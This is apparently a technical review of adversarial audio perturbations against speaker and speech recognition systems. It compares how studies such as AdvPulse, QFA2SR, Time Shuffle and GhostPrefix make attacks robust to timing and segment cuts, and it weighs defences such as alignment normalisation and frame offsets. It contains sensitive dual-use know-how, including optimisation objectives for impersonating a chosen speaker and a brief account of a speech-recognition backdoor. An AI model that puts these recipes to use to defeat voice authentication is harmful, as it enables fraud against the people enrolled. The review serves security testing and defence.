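$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\;\tau\sim U(0,\,L-K)}\Big[\, J\big(p(x+\mathrm{Shift}(\delta,\tau)),\,y\big)+\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert_2\Big].$$

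- *x* ~ μ is a random recording of the person under attack. Averaging over recordings makes the perturbation work on utterances that the attacker has not heard.
- τ ~ *U*(0, *L* − *K*) is the delay. Every delay that keeps the whole perturbation inside the clip is equally likely, in steps of one sample.
- Shift(δ, τ) places the perturbation τ samples after the start of the clip, with silence on either side.
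- *p* gives the recogniser's probability for each enrolled speaker, *y* is the speaker the attacker wants it to name, and the loss *J* falls as the probability of *y* rises.
- α‖δ‖₂ penalises loudness, with α = 0.01. It is the same at every delay, because shifting a signal does not change its energy.

The version Li and colleagues tested has an extra term that pulls the perturbation towards a clip of birdsong, which constrains the optimisation.

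In their algorithm, each pass through the training recordings uses one random delay. The gradient updates the same *K* samples wherever the delay places them in the clip. Over many passes, changes that help at one delay and hurt at another tend to cancel, while changes that help at most delays accumulate.

This τ is measured from the start of the clip. Because the speech is fixed within the clip, varying τ changes the perturbation's offset from the speech but not where the clip is cut. The perturbation also never crosses an edge of the clip. It might in live use, and a tester can include those cases by letting the delay run from −*K* to *L*. If the delay is uniform over that range, a 0.5 s perturbation falls fully inside a 3 s segment in 71% of cases (2.5 s out of 3.5 s) and fully inside a 1.75 s clip in 56%.

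### How much of the segment a short perturbation reaches

Li and colleagues first checked whether a very short perturbation could change the recogniser's decision at all. They made it attribute one speaker's clip to another speaker by adding about 0.16 s of signal, once over speech and once in a pause between words. They optimised a separate perturbation for each position, so the check shows only that a suitable one exists for each, and it is harder to find a single perturbation that works at every position.

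They attribute the effect to pooling. Suppose the perturbation alters a share *r* of the frame outputs and moves them by *d* on average. The pooled mean then moves by *rd*. A half-second perturbation covers 28.6% of a 1.75 s clip but only 16.7% of a 3 s segment, so it has to change the affected outputs 1.71 times as much in the longer segment to move the mean equally far.

The standard deviation moves too. If one component of every affected output rises by the same *d*, and those frames had an average value of μ before, the variance grows by

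$$r(1-r)\,d^2 .$$

With *d* = 2σ, for example, the mean moves by 0.57σ in the 1.75 s clip and by 0.33σ in the 3 s segment, while the standard deviation grows by 35% and 25%, respectively. The longer segment reduces the change in the standard deviation proportionally less than the change in the mean.

This arithmetic makes several assumptions:

- It counts time and ignores context. With the neighbouring frames that each output of the x-vector network draws on, the shares rise to about 38% and 22%.
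- The system keeps every frame. If the detector drops 1 s of silence from the 3 s segment, the share rises to 25%. If it drops the frames with the perturbation, the share is zero.
- All frames have equal weight, which is not the case with attentive pooling.
- The perturbation occurs once and lies wholly inside the segment.

Later layers and the scoring rule turn the pooled values into a decision, so a share also doesn't translate directly into a success rate. In speech recognition, *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) put a 2 s adversarial prefix before utterances of different lengths and counted a success when the word error rate rose by at least ten percentage points. On one test set, the attack succeeded for 95% to 98% of utterances in every length group, so dilution made almost no difference. The recogniser already had a word error rate of 26% on that set without any attack. On a second set,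 where the recogniser was more accurate without an attack, longer utterances offered some protection. Dilution probably matters most when the recogniser is accurate to begin with.

### What AdvPulse measured

AdvPulse attacked an x-vector speaker recogniser with ten enrolled speakers from VCTK, a collection of recordings of English speakers. Li and colleagues cropped the recordings to 1.75 s, and the system correctly identified the speaker in 97.2% of the unaltered test clips. They made one half-second perturbation for each of the 90 ordered pairs of speakers and added it to test clips at delays in steps of 1 ms. With a 10 ms hop, these steps put the perturbation at ten positions relative to the frames, so the test covers fractions of a hop.

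The system named the target in 96.9% of attempts. The rate was below 90% for six pairs, and the lowest was 83.2%. Li and colleagues count 1,125,000 attempts, which is 90 pairs times 1,250 delays times ten clips. The rate for each pair is therefore apparently based on only ten different recordings, which is weaker evidence than the total suggests.

The 96.9% is an average over delays, Ā in the earlier notation. Li and colleagues do not report the success rate at each delay or the worst delay for each clip. The attack could fail on every clip at about 39 of the 1,250 delays, in which case an attacker who can choose the delay always succeeds. It could also fail at every delay on about three clips in a hundred. The task was also fairly easy for the attacker, because the system must always pick one of ten speakers and the target only has to outscore the other nine. A verification system can reject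 everyone who scores below its threshold.

Li and colleagues tested perturbations from 0.1 to 0.6 s long on 20 clips from one speaker. The success rate rose steeply with length and exceeded 90% above 0.2 s, or 11% of the clip. They seem to have optimised the perturbations on the same 20 clips, which would inflate the success rates. The same share of a 3 s segment would be 0.34 s, but this is a guess because they tested no other clip length.

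For playback through air, they optimised the perturbation over 218 measured room responses and recorded background noise, as well as over delays. One loudspeaker played the speech and another played the perturbation, with no control over the delay between them.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office, first layout | 186 of 225 | 82.7% |
| Office, second layout | 208 of 225 | 92.4% |
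| Apartment | 209 of 225 | 92.9% |
| Parked car, engine off | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Parked car, engine idling | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Moving car | 37 of 50 | 74% |

The indoor average is 89.3%, 7.6 points below the digital result. Playback weakens an attack by more than this gap, because the perturbations in the physical tests had extra training for rooms and noise. Without such training, the attack by Xie and colleagues almost always failed in their simulated room. The physical tests covered only five pairs of speakers per setting, with one to three clips each.

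The perturbation played at 50 to 55 dB indoors, against about 60 dB for the speech, so it was far from quiet. Its level relative to the speech in the digital tests is unclear, because the published signal-to-noise ratio of 8.3 dB compares the perturbation with the birdsong clip rather than the speech.

Li and colleagues did not use live human speech to test their attack on the speaker recogniser, partly because they lacked training recordings of their participants. They tested the attack on live speech only against a system that recognises ten spoken commands, where 237 of 240 attempts succeeded.

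### A perturbation beside a live impostor

In *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had impostors speak live while a laptop played the perturbation. The system they attacked asks the user to read a new text each time. It checks whether the audio is a replay, whether the words are right and whether the voice matches. The attacker has full access to the speaker model but no access to the other two checks.

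They minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{15} \max\Big(\theta - s\big(f(x_i+\delta'),\, f(y)\big),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where the $x_i$ are 15 recordings of the impostor, *y* is the target's enrolled recording and δ′ is a short perturbation that repeats until it fills the recording. Sankala and colleagues use the same kind of term but sum over recordings of the target. A second stage reduces the perturbation's average strength across frequencies, so that the word check still passes. (*DUAP* (2026) has the opposite aim for the words: its universal perturbation makes a speaker identifier name a chosen person and disrupts the transcript as well.)

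According to Zhang and colleagues, a large enough set of recordings covers variation in start offset, emotion and wording. For offsets, this is a much weaker method than sampling delays, because the perturbation always starts at the first sample of the file and only the pause before the speech varies. Fifteen recordings therefore give 15 speech offsets, none of them measured. The procedure also repeats short recordings to match the length of the longest one, and the repeated speech can line up with a different part of the perturbation, which adds some unintended variety.

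The digital tests used 40 speakers, each with one target of the same gender and one of a different gender. On recordings outside the training set, the attack succeeded in 98.65% of same-gender and 96.40% of different-gender attempts, with the perturbation 22 to 24 dB below the speech. The first stage alone succeeded equally often, but its perturbation was louder, only about 17 dB below the speech. The model used attentive pooling and had an equal error rate of 1.36%. It verified speakers against a fixed threshold, so the test is closer to a login system than AdvPulse's ten-way choice is.

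Three volunteers took part in the physical tests. The headline success rate of 100% covers the two attacks between the two men, with 15 new sentences, against 80% for the first stage alone. If that means 30 attempts, a true failure rate of about 10% could still produce no failures. A person can hardly start speaking within a millisecond of a laptop's playback, so the result is good evidence that a repeated perturbation tolerates some delay. The perturbation fills the whole sentence, though, so a delay changes its alignment but hardly changes how much speech it covers. The 100% also refers to the voice check alone, and the replay detector accepted only 67.7% of 120 such recordings.

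Neither study isolates the benefit of training over offsets. Li and colleagues report no version that trained at a fixed delay. The two versions that Zhang and colleagues compare used the same recordings, and hence the same start offsets, so the gap between 80% and 100% must have another cause. Isolating the benefit takes four measurements:

| Training | Test at the fixed delay | Test over all delays |
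|---|---|---|
| One fixed delay | Strength with perfect timing | Tolerance without special training |
| Random delays | Cost of being robust | Strength with unknown timing |

AdvPulse reports only the bottom-right cell. If a perturbation trained at one delay worked equally well over all delays, pooling would explain the 96.9% and the averaging would be unnecessary. If it worked much worse, tests with fixed-delay perturbations would understate the danger. The comparison must use the same training clips, perturbation length and loudness throughout.

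### Evidence from speech recognition

A study of speech recognition comes closer to this comparison. In *AudioFool*, Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that classify one-second spoken commands, aiming to cause any wrong answer. They compared two kinds of universal perturbation, and their published algorithm uses no random shifts for either. They optimised the first kind directly as a waveform. For the second, they chose the strengths of a set of frequencies, converted them into a short wave and repeated it, so that shifting the wave by one period changes nothing. A shorter period tolerates more shifts but leaves fewer frequencies to choose from. A 30 ms period allows frequencies 33 Hz apart, while a 10 ms period allows only multiples of 100 Hz. They designed for shifts within 30 ms, roughly the time sound takes to travel 10 m.

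Fakih and colleagues then shifted 100 perturbations of each kind through most of the one-second clip. The periodic ones were more stable on average, but the plotted averages for both kinds lie between about 65% and 72% at every shift. (The axis is labelled accuracy and the caption says fooling rate, but the range is narrow either way.) Ordinary universal perturbations thus lost at most a few points under shifts not included in their training. This suggests the top-right cell of the table might be high for universal perturbations, at least when any wrong answer counts as success, which is easier to achieve than a particular wrong answer. The shifts were cyclic, so whatever left the end of the clip re-entered at the start. This lets the test isolate the effect of alignment from that of coverage, but a real delay would leave a gap in the perturbation.

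Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, trained perturbations with and without random time shifts. The attack must make wav2vec 2.0 transcribe a chosen sentence exactly after playback through a loudspeaker. At every optimisation step, the algorithm adds random lengths of silence to both ends of the mixture of speech and perturbation. The two move together, so the shifts change the segment offset but not the speech offset. In the table, λ is the weight of a penalty on the audible part of the perturbation.

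| λ | Random shifts in training | Exact sentence | Phoneme error rate | Word error rate | Optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.5 h |
| 0 | Yes | 0 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.0 h |
| 0.15 | No | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 5.0 h |
| 0.15 | Yes | 4 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 11.5 h |

Each row comes from ten playbacks of one file. The shifted version succeeded four times and the unshifted version once, which is weak evidence, since chance alone would give the shifted version at least that large an advantage about 15% of the time. The phoneme error rate, measured against the sentence the attacker wants, is stronger evidence because it fell by at least 70% in both comparisons. But the shifted versions also took about twice as long to optimise, which may explain some of the improvement.

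GhostPrefix, an attack by Liu and colleagues, plays its perturbation before the speech instead of over it. For playback through air, they train the prefix with up to 2 s of random silence on each side, so its position in the recording and the gap before the speech both vary. The attack inserted a chosen phrase into the transcript in 91.5% of attempts through air and replaced the whole transcript in 89.5%. The digital rates were 97.6% and 93.4%, but those tests joined the prefix directly to the speech. Liu and colleagues report no results for a prefix trained without the random silence, so how much it helped is unknown.

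Perturbation length mattered more than in AdvPulse. On four speech recognition models, a 1 s prefix inserted the phrase in 93% to 99.9% of attempts, a 0.5 s prefix in 8% to 90%, and a 0.25 s prefix almost never. Making a recogniser output a sentence probably takes more signal than changing one label.

Success rates at each offset are more informative than any of these averages. *GhostWord* (2026) reports such rates for a backdoor in speech recognition, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that it responds to a trigger sound. On one model, Whisper Small, the success rate was 90.1% when the trigger was a quarter of the way from the middle of the target word to the middle of the next, 89.5% at three eighths and 82.1% at half. These rates do not apply to an untampered recogniser, which has not learned any trigger, but a tester could report speaker recognition results in the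 same form.

### What carries over to speaker recognition

Sampling offsets during optimisation works the same way for speech recognition and speaker recognition, because it needs only a model with gradients and a distribution of delays, but success rates from one task do not apply to the other. A transcript has an order, and a perturbation mostly affects the words near it. When Li and colleagues tried short perturbations on a full speech recogniser, the effect usually faded after two or three words. A pooled speaker embedding has no such order, so a perturbation's position within the segment should matter less.

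GhostPrefix relies on decoding, which a speaker recogniser does not have. In many of the models it attacks, each new word depends on the words already written, so control of the first few can affect the rest of the transcript. The attack can also make the model end the transcript before it reaches the real speech. In a speaker recogniser with plain pooling, a prefix can influence the result only through its own frames and the few neighbouring frames that share their context. If the segment starts where speech is detected, the prefix may fall outside it unless the prefix itself triggers the detector. The attack's success on transcripts therefore does not show how a prefix would affect speaker recognition.

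AdvPulse varied the speech offset and kept the cut fixed, while Protopopov did the reverse. A test of a speaker recogniser should sample both offsets and cuts, including any random crops that the system uses as a defence, and should let the perturbation run past the edges of the segment. Training a perturbation over more conditions takes longer, as Protopopov's times show, so a tester who stops after the number of steps that sufficed for one offset may find a weak attack and overestimate the recogniser's robustness.

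## Testing when the target's segment handling is unknown

An outside attacker usually knows neither the recogniser's parameters nor its rule for cutting audio. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model, called the surrogate, and then uses it unchanged on the target. When a transfer fails, a tester can't easily tell why, because the perturbation may have been too specific to the surrogate's weights, its way of cutting audio, or both.

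### What a perturbation can overfit

*QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares building a perturbation to training a network, with the audio samples in place of the weights. One second of audio at 16 kHz has 16,000 adjustable values, compared with 3,072 in a typical small test image, so the optimisation can easily find changes that work only on the surrogate. The surrogate and target can differ in training data, architecture, acoustic features, scoring and input preprocessing, which includes segment handling.

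Perturbations can fail to transfer between models that differ only in their weights. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of an 18-layer ResNet with the same features, training data and scoring method, one trained for identification and the other for verification. They optimised perturbations on one version to make it identify the speaker as a chosen person out of ten. The perturbations worked on the other version in 0.5% of attempts in one direction and 1.2% in the reverse direction. Between two x-vector systems, the rates were 23.7% and 3.4%. A tester can therefore learn almost nothing about timing from a transfer rate of 0.5%.

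*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series (2022)* isolates the effect of timing better, though it tests networks that classify spoken commands. The perturbation repeats in a cycle at 10 dB below the speech, and the test varies when the speech starts. An ablation removes the random time shifts from training.

| Attack | Training | Success at zero shift | Success at other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
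| White-box | Fixed timing | 35% | Below 15% |
| White-box | Random shifts | About 30–37% | About 30–37% |
| Black-box | Fixed timing | 13% | Below 8% |
| Black-box | Random shifts | About 15–20% | About 15–20% |

Making the perturbations with random shifts weakened the white-box attack little or not at all at zero shift, and slightly strengthened the black-box attack even at zero shift. But Fakih and colleagues, who also tested spoken commands, found that ordinary universal perturbations lost at most a few points when shifted. Overfitting to timing evidently depends on how the attacker makes the perturbation, so a tester has to measure it.

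In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems (2020)*, perturbations made on an older statistical system transferred well to an x-vector system, but the attack changed the acoustic features directly. Features are computed after framing, so such a perturbation can't be misaligned with the frames, and early transfer results like this one may look too favourable. Waveform attacks have transferred less well. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification (2022)* tried to make "master voices", recordings that each match many enrolled people, and those optimised as waveforms generally did not transfer between speaker models. In speech recognition, most of the baseline attacks in *Beyond Waveform Robustness (2026)* transferred poorly from one model family to another.

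### How Time Shuffle works

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Deng, Ye and colleagues, in *Time Shuffle*, proposed to reduce overfitting by rearranging the audio during optimisation. The method cuts the attacked recording into *n* pieces, puts them in random order and computes the gradient on the result. It does this *M* times and adds the gradients to the ordinary one:

$$g = \nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) + w\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\Pi_m(x+\delta)\big).$$

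Here $\Pi_m$ is the *m*-th random rearrangement. The attack then moves each sample of δ by a fixed step in the direction of the sign of *g* and clips the result to the permitted range. Deng and colleagues used three pieces, three rearrangements and w = 1/3, so the shuffled gradients together have the same weight as the ordinary one. They ran 30 steps of 0.001 with a limit of 0.03, where full scale is 1.

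Each gradient returns to the sample it came from, wherever the shuffle put that sample. The shuffle changes each piece's position in the recording and its neighbours, but not the offset between the speech and the perturbation, because the two move together.

The method has two versions:

- Segment-level shuffling cuts the whole recording into pieces. With three pieces A, B and C, the model might receive C, A, B.
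- Phoneme-level shuffling keeps the speech sounds in order but cuts each one into pieces and rearranges those. A 90 ms vowel becomes three 30 ms pieces in a new order.

The second version, which uses 30 ms pieces, disrupts far more frames than the first. Three long pieces have only two joins, so about five of the 998 frames in a 10 s recording cross a join. With 30 ms pieces, about five frames in six cross a join, because a 25 ms frame fits inside a piece only if it starts in the first 5 ms.

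### What the sensitivity test measured

Before running any attacks, Deng and colleagues checked how much shuffling alone changes a recogniser's output. For speaker verification, they measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each shuffled recording and its original. HuBERT is a large pretrained speech network, adapted here for speaker verification.

| Shuffle | HuBERT | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet |
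|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording, 3 pieces | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Whole recording, 5 pieces | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Each phoneme, 3 pieces | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Each phoneme, 5 pieces | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The values of 0.98 and 0.99 are about what we would expect with pooling, because it ignores order and two joins would affect few of the outputs being pooled. With the x-vector network's 15-frame context, they would affect only about 3% of the outputs in a 10 s recording. HuBERT's value may be lower because it uses self-attention across the recording.

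Deng and colleagues present a similarity of 0.84 as 84% of the original performance, but the figure measures how closely a recording matches a rearranged copy of itself, not accuracy. In real verification, the two recordings contain different speech, and their similarity is lower even before any shuffling.

The result also depends on how finely the shuffle cuts the audio. A network that tolerates three long pieces in any order can still fail badly when individual frames are shuffled. When Neururer and colleagues shuffled the frames of 4 s test segments from VoxCeleb, the equal error rate of a Fast ResNet-34 trained on ordinary speech rose from 2.39% to 23.45%. A version trained on shuffled frames reached 6.60% on shuffled test segments. Much of the increase therefore came from the mismatch between training and test, but frame order still carried useful information.

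### What Time Shuffle gained

For the transfer test, Deng and colleagues built perturbations on HuBERT for 300 utterances of read speech and tested them on ECAPA-TDNN and ResNet. The table gives the average similarity between the attacked and original embeddings. Lower values are better for the attacker.

| Attack | HuBERT (surrogate) | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 0.052 | 0.647 | 0.671 |
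| With random masking | 0.356 | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| With spectrum changes | 0.324 | 0.604 | 0.637 |
| With injected noise | 0.447 | 0.587 | 0.634 |
| Time Shuffle, whole recording | 0.067 | 0.631 | 0.656 |
| Time Shuffle, within phonemes | 0.020 | 0.586 | 0.613 |

Three further baselines did slightly or clearly worse than the basic attack on both targets.

Segment-level shuffling improved on the basic attack by only about 0.016. Deng and colleagues suggest that three pieces are too few for recordings this long. Phoneme-level shuffling gained about 0.06, but injecting noise, which does not change timing, gained nearly as much. Phoneme-level shuffling also changes the content of most frames, so its advantage could come from general disruption of the features. The results therefore show that varying the input helps the attack transfer, but they are weak evidence that overfitting to time order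 was the problem.

The headline gain of 14.7% for speaker verification comes from adding phoneme-level shuffling to six existing attacks. Their average similarity to the original voice on the two targets fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the distance (one minus the similarity) rose by 14.7%, from 0.34 to 0.39. (The individual results for the six attacks average 0.67 without shuffling, which would make the gain a little larger.) Shuffling strengthened random masking, lowering its similarity from 0.74 to 0.58, but weakened the attack based on spectrum changes, raising its similarity from 0.62 to about 0.71.

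Deng and colleagues tested no defence and set no acceptance threshold for speaker verification, so these results are not success rates. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for their own ECAPA-TDNN at its equal error rate, which gave 0.40. At that threshold, the average attacked recording, with a similarity of 0.586, would still match its own original. It might fail against a separate enrolment recording, where the similarity starts lower, but the experiment doesn't include one.

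The goal is also an easy one. The verification loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) = 1 - s\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

and the attack maximises it, which pushes a voice away from its own identity. Many directions in the embedding space lead away from a given voice. An impersonator has to come close to one particular other voice, on a model that may place that voice elsewhere. Time Shuffle's results therefore say little about whether an attacker could pass as a chosen person.

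### Random time changes in QFA2SR

Chen and colleagues attempt the harder task of making a recogniser accept an impostor as an enrolled person, without querying the target while building the perturbation. Their method optimises over several surrogates at once and randomly alters the audio in time and frequency. At each step it averages the loss over five random draws, as in expectation over transformation.

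Four of the changes concern time:

- Speed alteration plays the recording up to 5% faster or slower.
- Chunk dropping silences four or five stretches of about 0.3 s.
- Time warping stretches part of the feature sequence and compresses the rest.
- Time masking sets two runs of up to 90 frames to zero.

An ablation applies each change separately, with one x-vector system as the surrogate and another as the target. It limits the perturbation to 0.02 and uses 300 steps. The figures are success rates when the attacker and the target system have different enrolment recordings of the same people.

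| Change during optimisation | Chosen person | Any enrolled person | Chosen person, set phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 37.0% | 29.5% |
| Speed alteration | 38.1% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Chunk dropping | 36.1% | 46.5% | 42.0% |
| Time warping | 26.3% | 40.5% | 33.5% |
| Time masking | 27.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Added noise | 40.6% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| All changes combined | 64.1% | 85.0% | 57.0% |

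(Chunk dropping used fewer and shorter chunks in the last two columns, because the settings that were best for the first column made those attacks worse.)

The first column is based on 1,000 recordings and the others on 200 each, so gaps of a few points in the last two columns mean little. Chen and colleagues also chose the settings on the same pair of models, which favours every change over the baseline. For example, the eight settings for time warping gave between 23.7% and 26.3% in the first column, and the table contains the best of them. Time warping probably had no effect in that column.

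The evidence for chunk dropping is stronger. In the first column, success rose fairly steadily from 24.5% with chunks of 1,000 samples to 36.1% with chunks of 5,000, the longest tested. A perturbation that has to work with different stretches missing can't rely on any one of them, which should also help when the target includes different speech.

Speed alteration is harder to interpret because it has two effects that the ablation can't separate. Playing the recording 5% faster makes a sound one second in arrive about 48 ms early, nearly five hops, so the perturbation passes through many positions relative to the frames. It also raises the pitch and every other frequency. Too much variation lowers the success rate, which fell to 10.0% with speeds from 70% to 130%, well below the rate without any change.

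When Chen and colleagues used eight surrogates, the random changes raised success from 60.0% to 89.4% on ECAPA-TDNN and from 6.5% to 14.7% on one of the ResNets. They also raised success on three commercial services, whose preprocessing outsiders can't inspect, from 43% to 90%, from 17% to 40% and from 26% to 46% when the surrogates and the services used the same enrolment recordings. Whatever segment rules those services use, they did not stop the attack. However, the perturbations were only about 11 dB below the speech, much louder than those in the white-box attacks by Sankala and Zhang and their colleagues.

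Chen and colleagues tested seven defences that transform the audio, such as smoothing and filtering. On an x-vector system, downsampling raised the share of attacked recordings that the system handled correctly from 10.4% to 88.6%, but reduced the share of genuine speakers it recognised from 97.2% to 44.8%. With average smoothing, the system still recognised 91.5% of genuine speakers, but the smoothing stopped almost no attacks. None of the seven defences moves the edges of a segment, so these results don't show how well moving them would work as a defence.

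### Order, content and frame position

A recogniser that barely reacts to shuffled audio may still react to a different cut, so an attack may not carry over to that cut. This is because a different cut can remove part of the recording, whereas shuffling keeps all of it. Suppose an attack depends on the first 4 s of a 12 s recording. Shuffling three pieces leaves those 4 s in the segment every time, but a random 4 s window, with every start from 0 to 8 s equally likely, misses them completely half the time.

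Results on clean speech are a poor guide to how much segment handling matters under attack. Neururer and colleagues also compared test frames drawn from one 4 s stretch with frames drawn from the whole utterance. For a Fast ResNet-34 trained on shuffled frames from whole utterances, the equal error rates were 6.58% and 6.69% respectively, so the choice hardly mattered on average. It could matter more under attack, because an attacker may influence only part of the utterance, while the speaker's voice is present throughout.

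Frame position is a separate matter. Neururer and colleagues rearranged finished frames, so the samples inside each frame never changed, whereas cutting the recording half a hop later changes every frame. Time Shuffle rearranges the waveform, which incidentally shifts the frames a little. Three equal pieces of a 10 s recording have about 53,333 samples each, or 333 hops of 10 ms plus 53 samples. Each piece can therefore occupy only three of the 160 possible positions relative to the frames, or only one if the piece length is a whole number of hops. High similarity after such a shuffle is very weak evidence about the other positions.

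A tester can separate the effects of weights and segment rules with four measurements of the same perturbations.

| Target's weights | Surrogate's segment rule | Different segment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same as surrogate | Strength of the attack | Overfitting to timing |
| Different | Overfitting to the model | Transfer to an unknown system |

Neither Deng et al. nor Chen et al. report the top-right cell, although it needs only one model and a second way of cutting the audio. This cell matters most when attacks transfer poorly between models. If the bottom-left cell is near 0.5%, as with the two ResNets, the bottom-right cell can't be much lower, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the segment rule makes no difference.

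A strong test should also let the attacker optimise the perturbation for several possible segment rules. QFA2SR treats each combination of surrogate and random change as a separate model, and rescales the losses so that none dominates. The optimisation could include different start points, segment lengths and fractions of a hop in the same way. The tester should keep at least one segment rule out of the optimisation, because success on the rules used to build the perturbation doesn't show that it transfers to a new one.

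## Choosing preprocessing and normalising segment alignment

If an attack depends on where the recogniser cuts the audio into segments, a defender can standardise the cut points, move them, or alter the audio before it reaches the network. Such preprocessing is appealing largely because operators can often add it to a trained model without retraining. How well it works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it.

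### Cutting every recording by the same rule

Alignment normalisation ties the cut to the speech instead of the start of the file. A simple version has four steps:

1. A voice activity detector finds the first sample of speech, $\hat v$.
2. The system discards everything before $\hat v - m$, where the margin *m* protects soft beginnings of words.
3. Frame 0 starts at the first remaining sample, and a new frame starts every *H* samples until the segment reaches a fixed length.
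4. If the recording is too short, the system fills the rest by a fixed rule, such as adding zeros or repeating the speech.

In the earlier recording, speech and perturbation both start at sample 12,800, and the cut falls 30 ms before them. Adding 5,000 samples of silence to the front of the file moves both by 31.25 hops. If the segment starts at the beginning of the file, the frames then fall a quarter of a hop away from their old position on the perturbation. With normalisation, the cut also moves by 5,000 samples, so every frame contains the same samples as before.

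The perturbation's position in the segment was *v* + τ − *c*. If the detector finds the true onset, *c* = *v* − *m* and the position becomes

$$v + \tau - (v - m) = \tau + m .$$

After normalisation, the result no longer depends on when the speech starts, so leading silence doesn't matter. The speech offset τ is unchanged because the rule shifts the speech and the perturbation together. For example, a perturbation that starts 20 ms late relative to the speech is still 20 ms late.

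Real detectors are less precise. Suppose a detector makes one decision per 160 samples, counting from the start of the file, and marks the start of the block in which speech begins. In the padded file, speech starts at sample 17,800, inside a block that starts at 17,760, so the cut comes 40 samples early and the quarter-hop error returns. The rule therefore has to locate the onset to the exact sample, for example by taking the first sample above a set level. That works for exact digital copies, but in a new recording background noise can shift the detected onset.

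Padding can also disturb the alignment. If a trimmed recording has 31,960 samples (199.75 hops) and the system repeats it, the second copy starts three quarters of a hop off the frame grid and the third starts half a hop off. A perturbation in the recording then occurs at three different alignments in one segment. Trimming the recording to a whole number of hops before repeating it avoids this.

### How a predictable cut helps the attacker

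An attacker who submits a file and knows the alignment rule can run it to find where the segment will be cut, so the defender can't rely on keeping the cut secret. A random window at least forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works at many offsets.

Trimming also does little to hinder gradient-based attacks. The cut point can jump abruptly as the input changes, but once it is fixed, the remaining samples pass through unchanged and the gradient with respect to them is exact. The attacker still has to check that the perturbation has not moved the detected onset.

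Without normalisation, an attacker whose perturbation works at only a few offsets can resubmit the file with different amounts of silence in front until one succeeds. Normalising with a precise onset rule prevents this, because all these versions give the same segment. But a faint sound before the speech might trigger the detector early and move the cut, which would let the attacker vary the offset again. A tester should therefore try shifting the detected onset as well as adding silence.

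An attacker who plays a perturbation beside a live speaker still doesn't know τ after normalisation. Normalisation reduces the unknown offsets from two to one, which if anything makes it easier to optimise the perturbation over the remaining range.

The main benefit of normalising segment alignment may be that the same recording gets the same score however much silence precedes it, which also makes attack results easier to reproduce. None of the speaker recognition studies cited here tests it as a defence. The closest evidence comes from speech recognition and concerns the opposite approach, deliberately shifting the frames.

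### Moving the frames by half a hop

In *Defending and Detecting Audio Adversarial Example using Frame Offsets*, Gong, Yan and colleagues (2021) added a short silence to the start of every recording to shift where the frames fall. They first tested this on a network that sorts clips into ten spoken commands, against an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to find a perturbation. With a 10 ms hop, 5 ms of silence cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 5.6%.

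The size of the drop is surprising because the speech and perturbation stayed aligned with each other. But these perturbations were fragile in general. Downsampling cut their success to 10.2%, coarse rounding of the samples to 8.2% and smoothing to 20.8%.

A second test, on the DeepSpeech transcription system, gives better evidence that frame position was responsible. Each figure below is a word error rate, measured against the words actually spoken, divided by the rate without the defence. Each range covers three speech collections.

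| Silence added | Clean speech | Attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| One third of a hop | 0.93–1.10 | 0.60–0.92 |
| Half a hop | 0.95–1.05 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three quarters of a hop | 0.96–0.98 | 0.74–0.96 |
| One hop | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, a quarter to three quarters | 0.93–1.08 | 0.59–0.90 |

Adding a whole hop of silence, the largest amount, has no effect on the attacked speech because it only renumbers the frames. Adding half a hop works best and hardly affects clean speech, whereas downsampling raised the clean word error rate by 25% to 77%. But a ratio of 0.51 still leaves about half the errors, so the defence disrupts the attacker's sentence without fully recovering the speaker's.

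Gong, Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel a fixed offset by adding the rest of the hop, so they also tested a random offset, which worked nearly as well. The attacks in this test were still not adapted to the defence.

Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) had shown a few months earlier, in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, that an attacker who knows about random offsets can train for them. They first tested ordinary perturbations against DeepSpeech, whose hop is 320 samples. With no added silence, each perturbation produced its target sentence exactly. At other offsets, the transcript differed from the target by up to about 30 character edits, but the error fell again at 320 and 640 samples, which are one and two whole hops.

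They then placed *R* samples of silence after the recording and 320 − *R* before it, drawing a new *R* from 1 to 320 at every optimisation step. After *N* steps, the expected number of different offsets tried is

$$320\left(1-\left(\tfrac{319}{320}\right)^{N}\right),$$

or about 306 for *N* = 1,000. Three of the four new perturbations produced the target sentence at every offset tested, and the fourth was never more than one character off. A fifth, hidden in a music clip, also worked at every offset. Five examples are few, but the pattern is clear: against this attacker, a random offset within one hop does almost nothing.

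The trained perturbations also came closer to their targets when played through a loudspeaker 10 cm from the microphone, but the errors remained large. Across the four speech examples, the average number of character edits fell from 19.2–35.3 to 17.6–29.6, for target sentences of 22 to 51 characters. Playback itself creates frame offsets, because sound travels only 2.1 cm per sample at 16 kHz. Moving the loudspeaker by 1.7 m therefore shifts the signal by half of a 10 ms hop. An attack that already works through air at varying distances probably tolerates the offsets that this defence adds.

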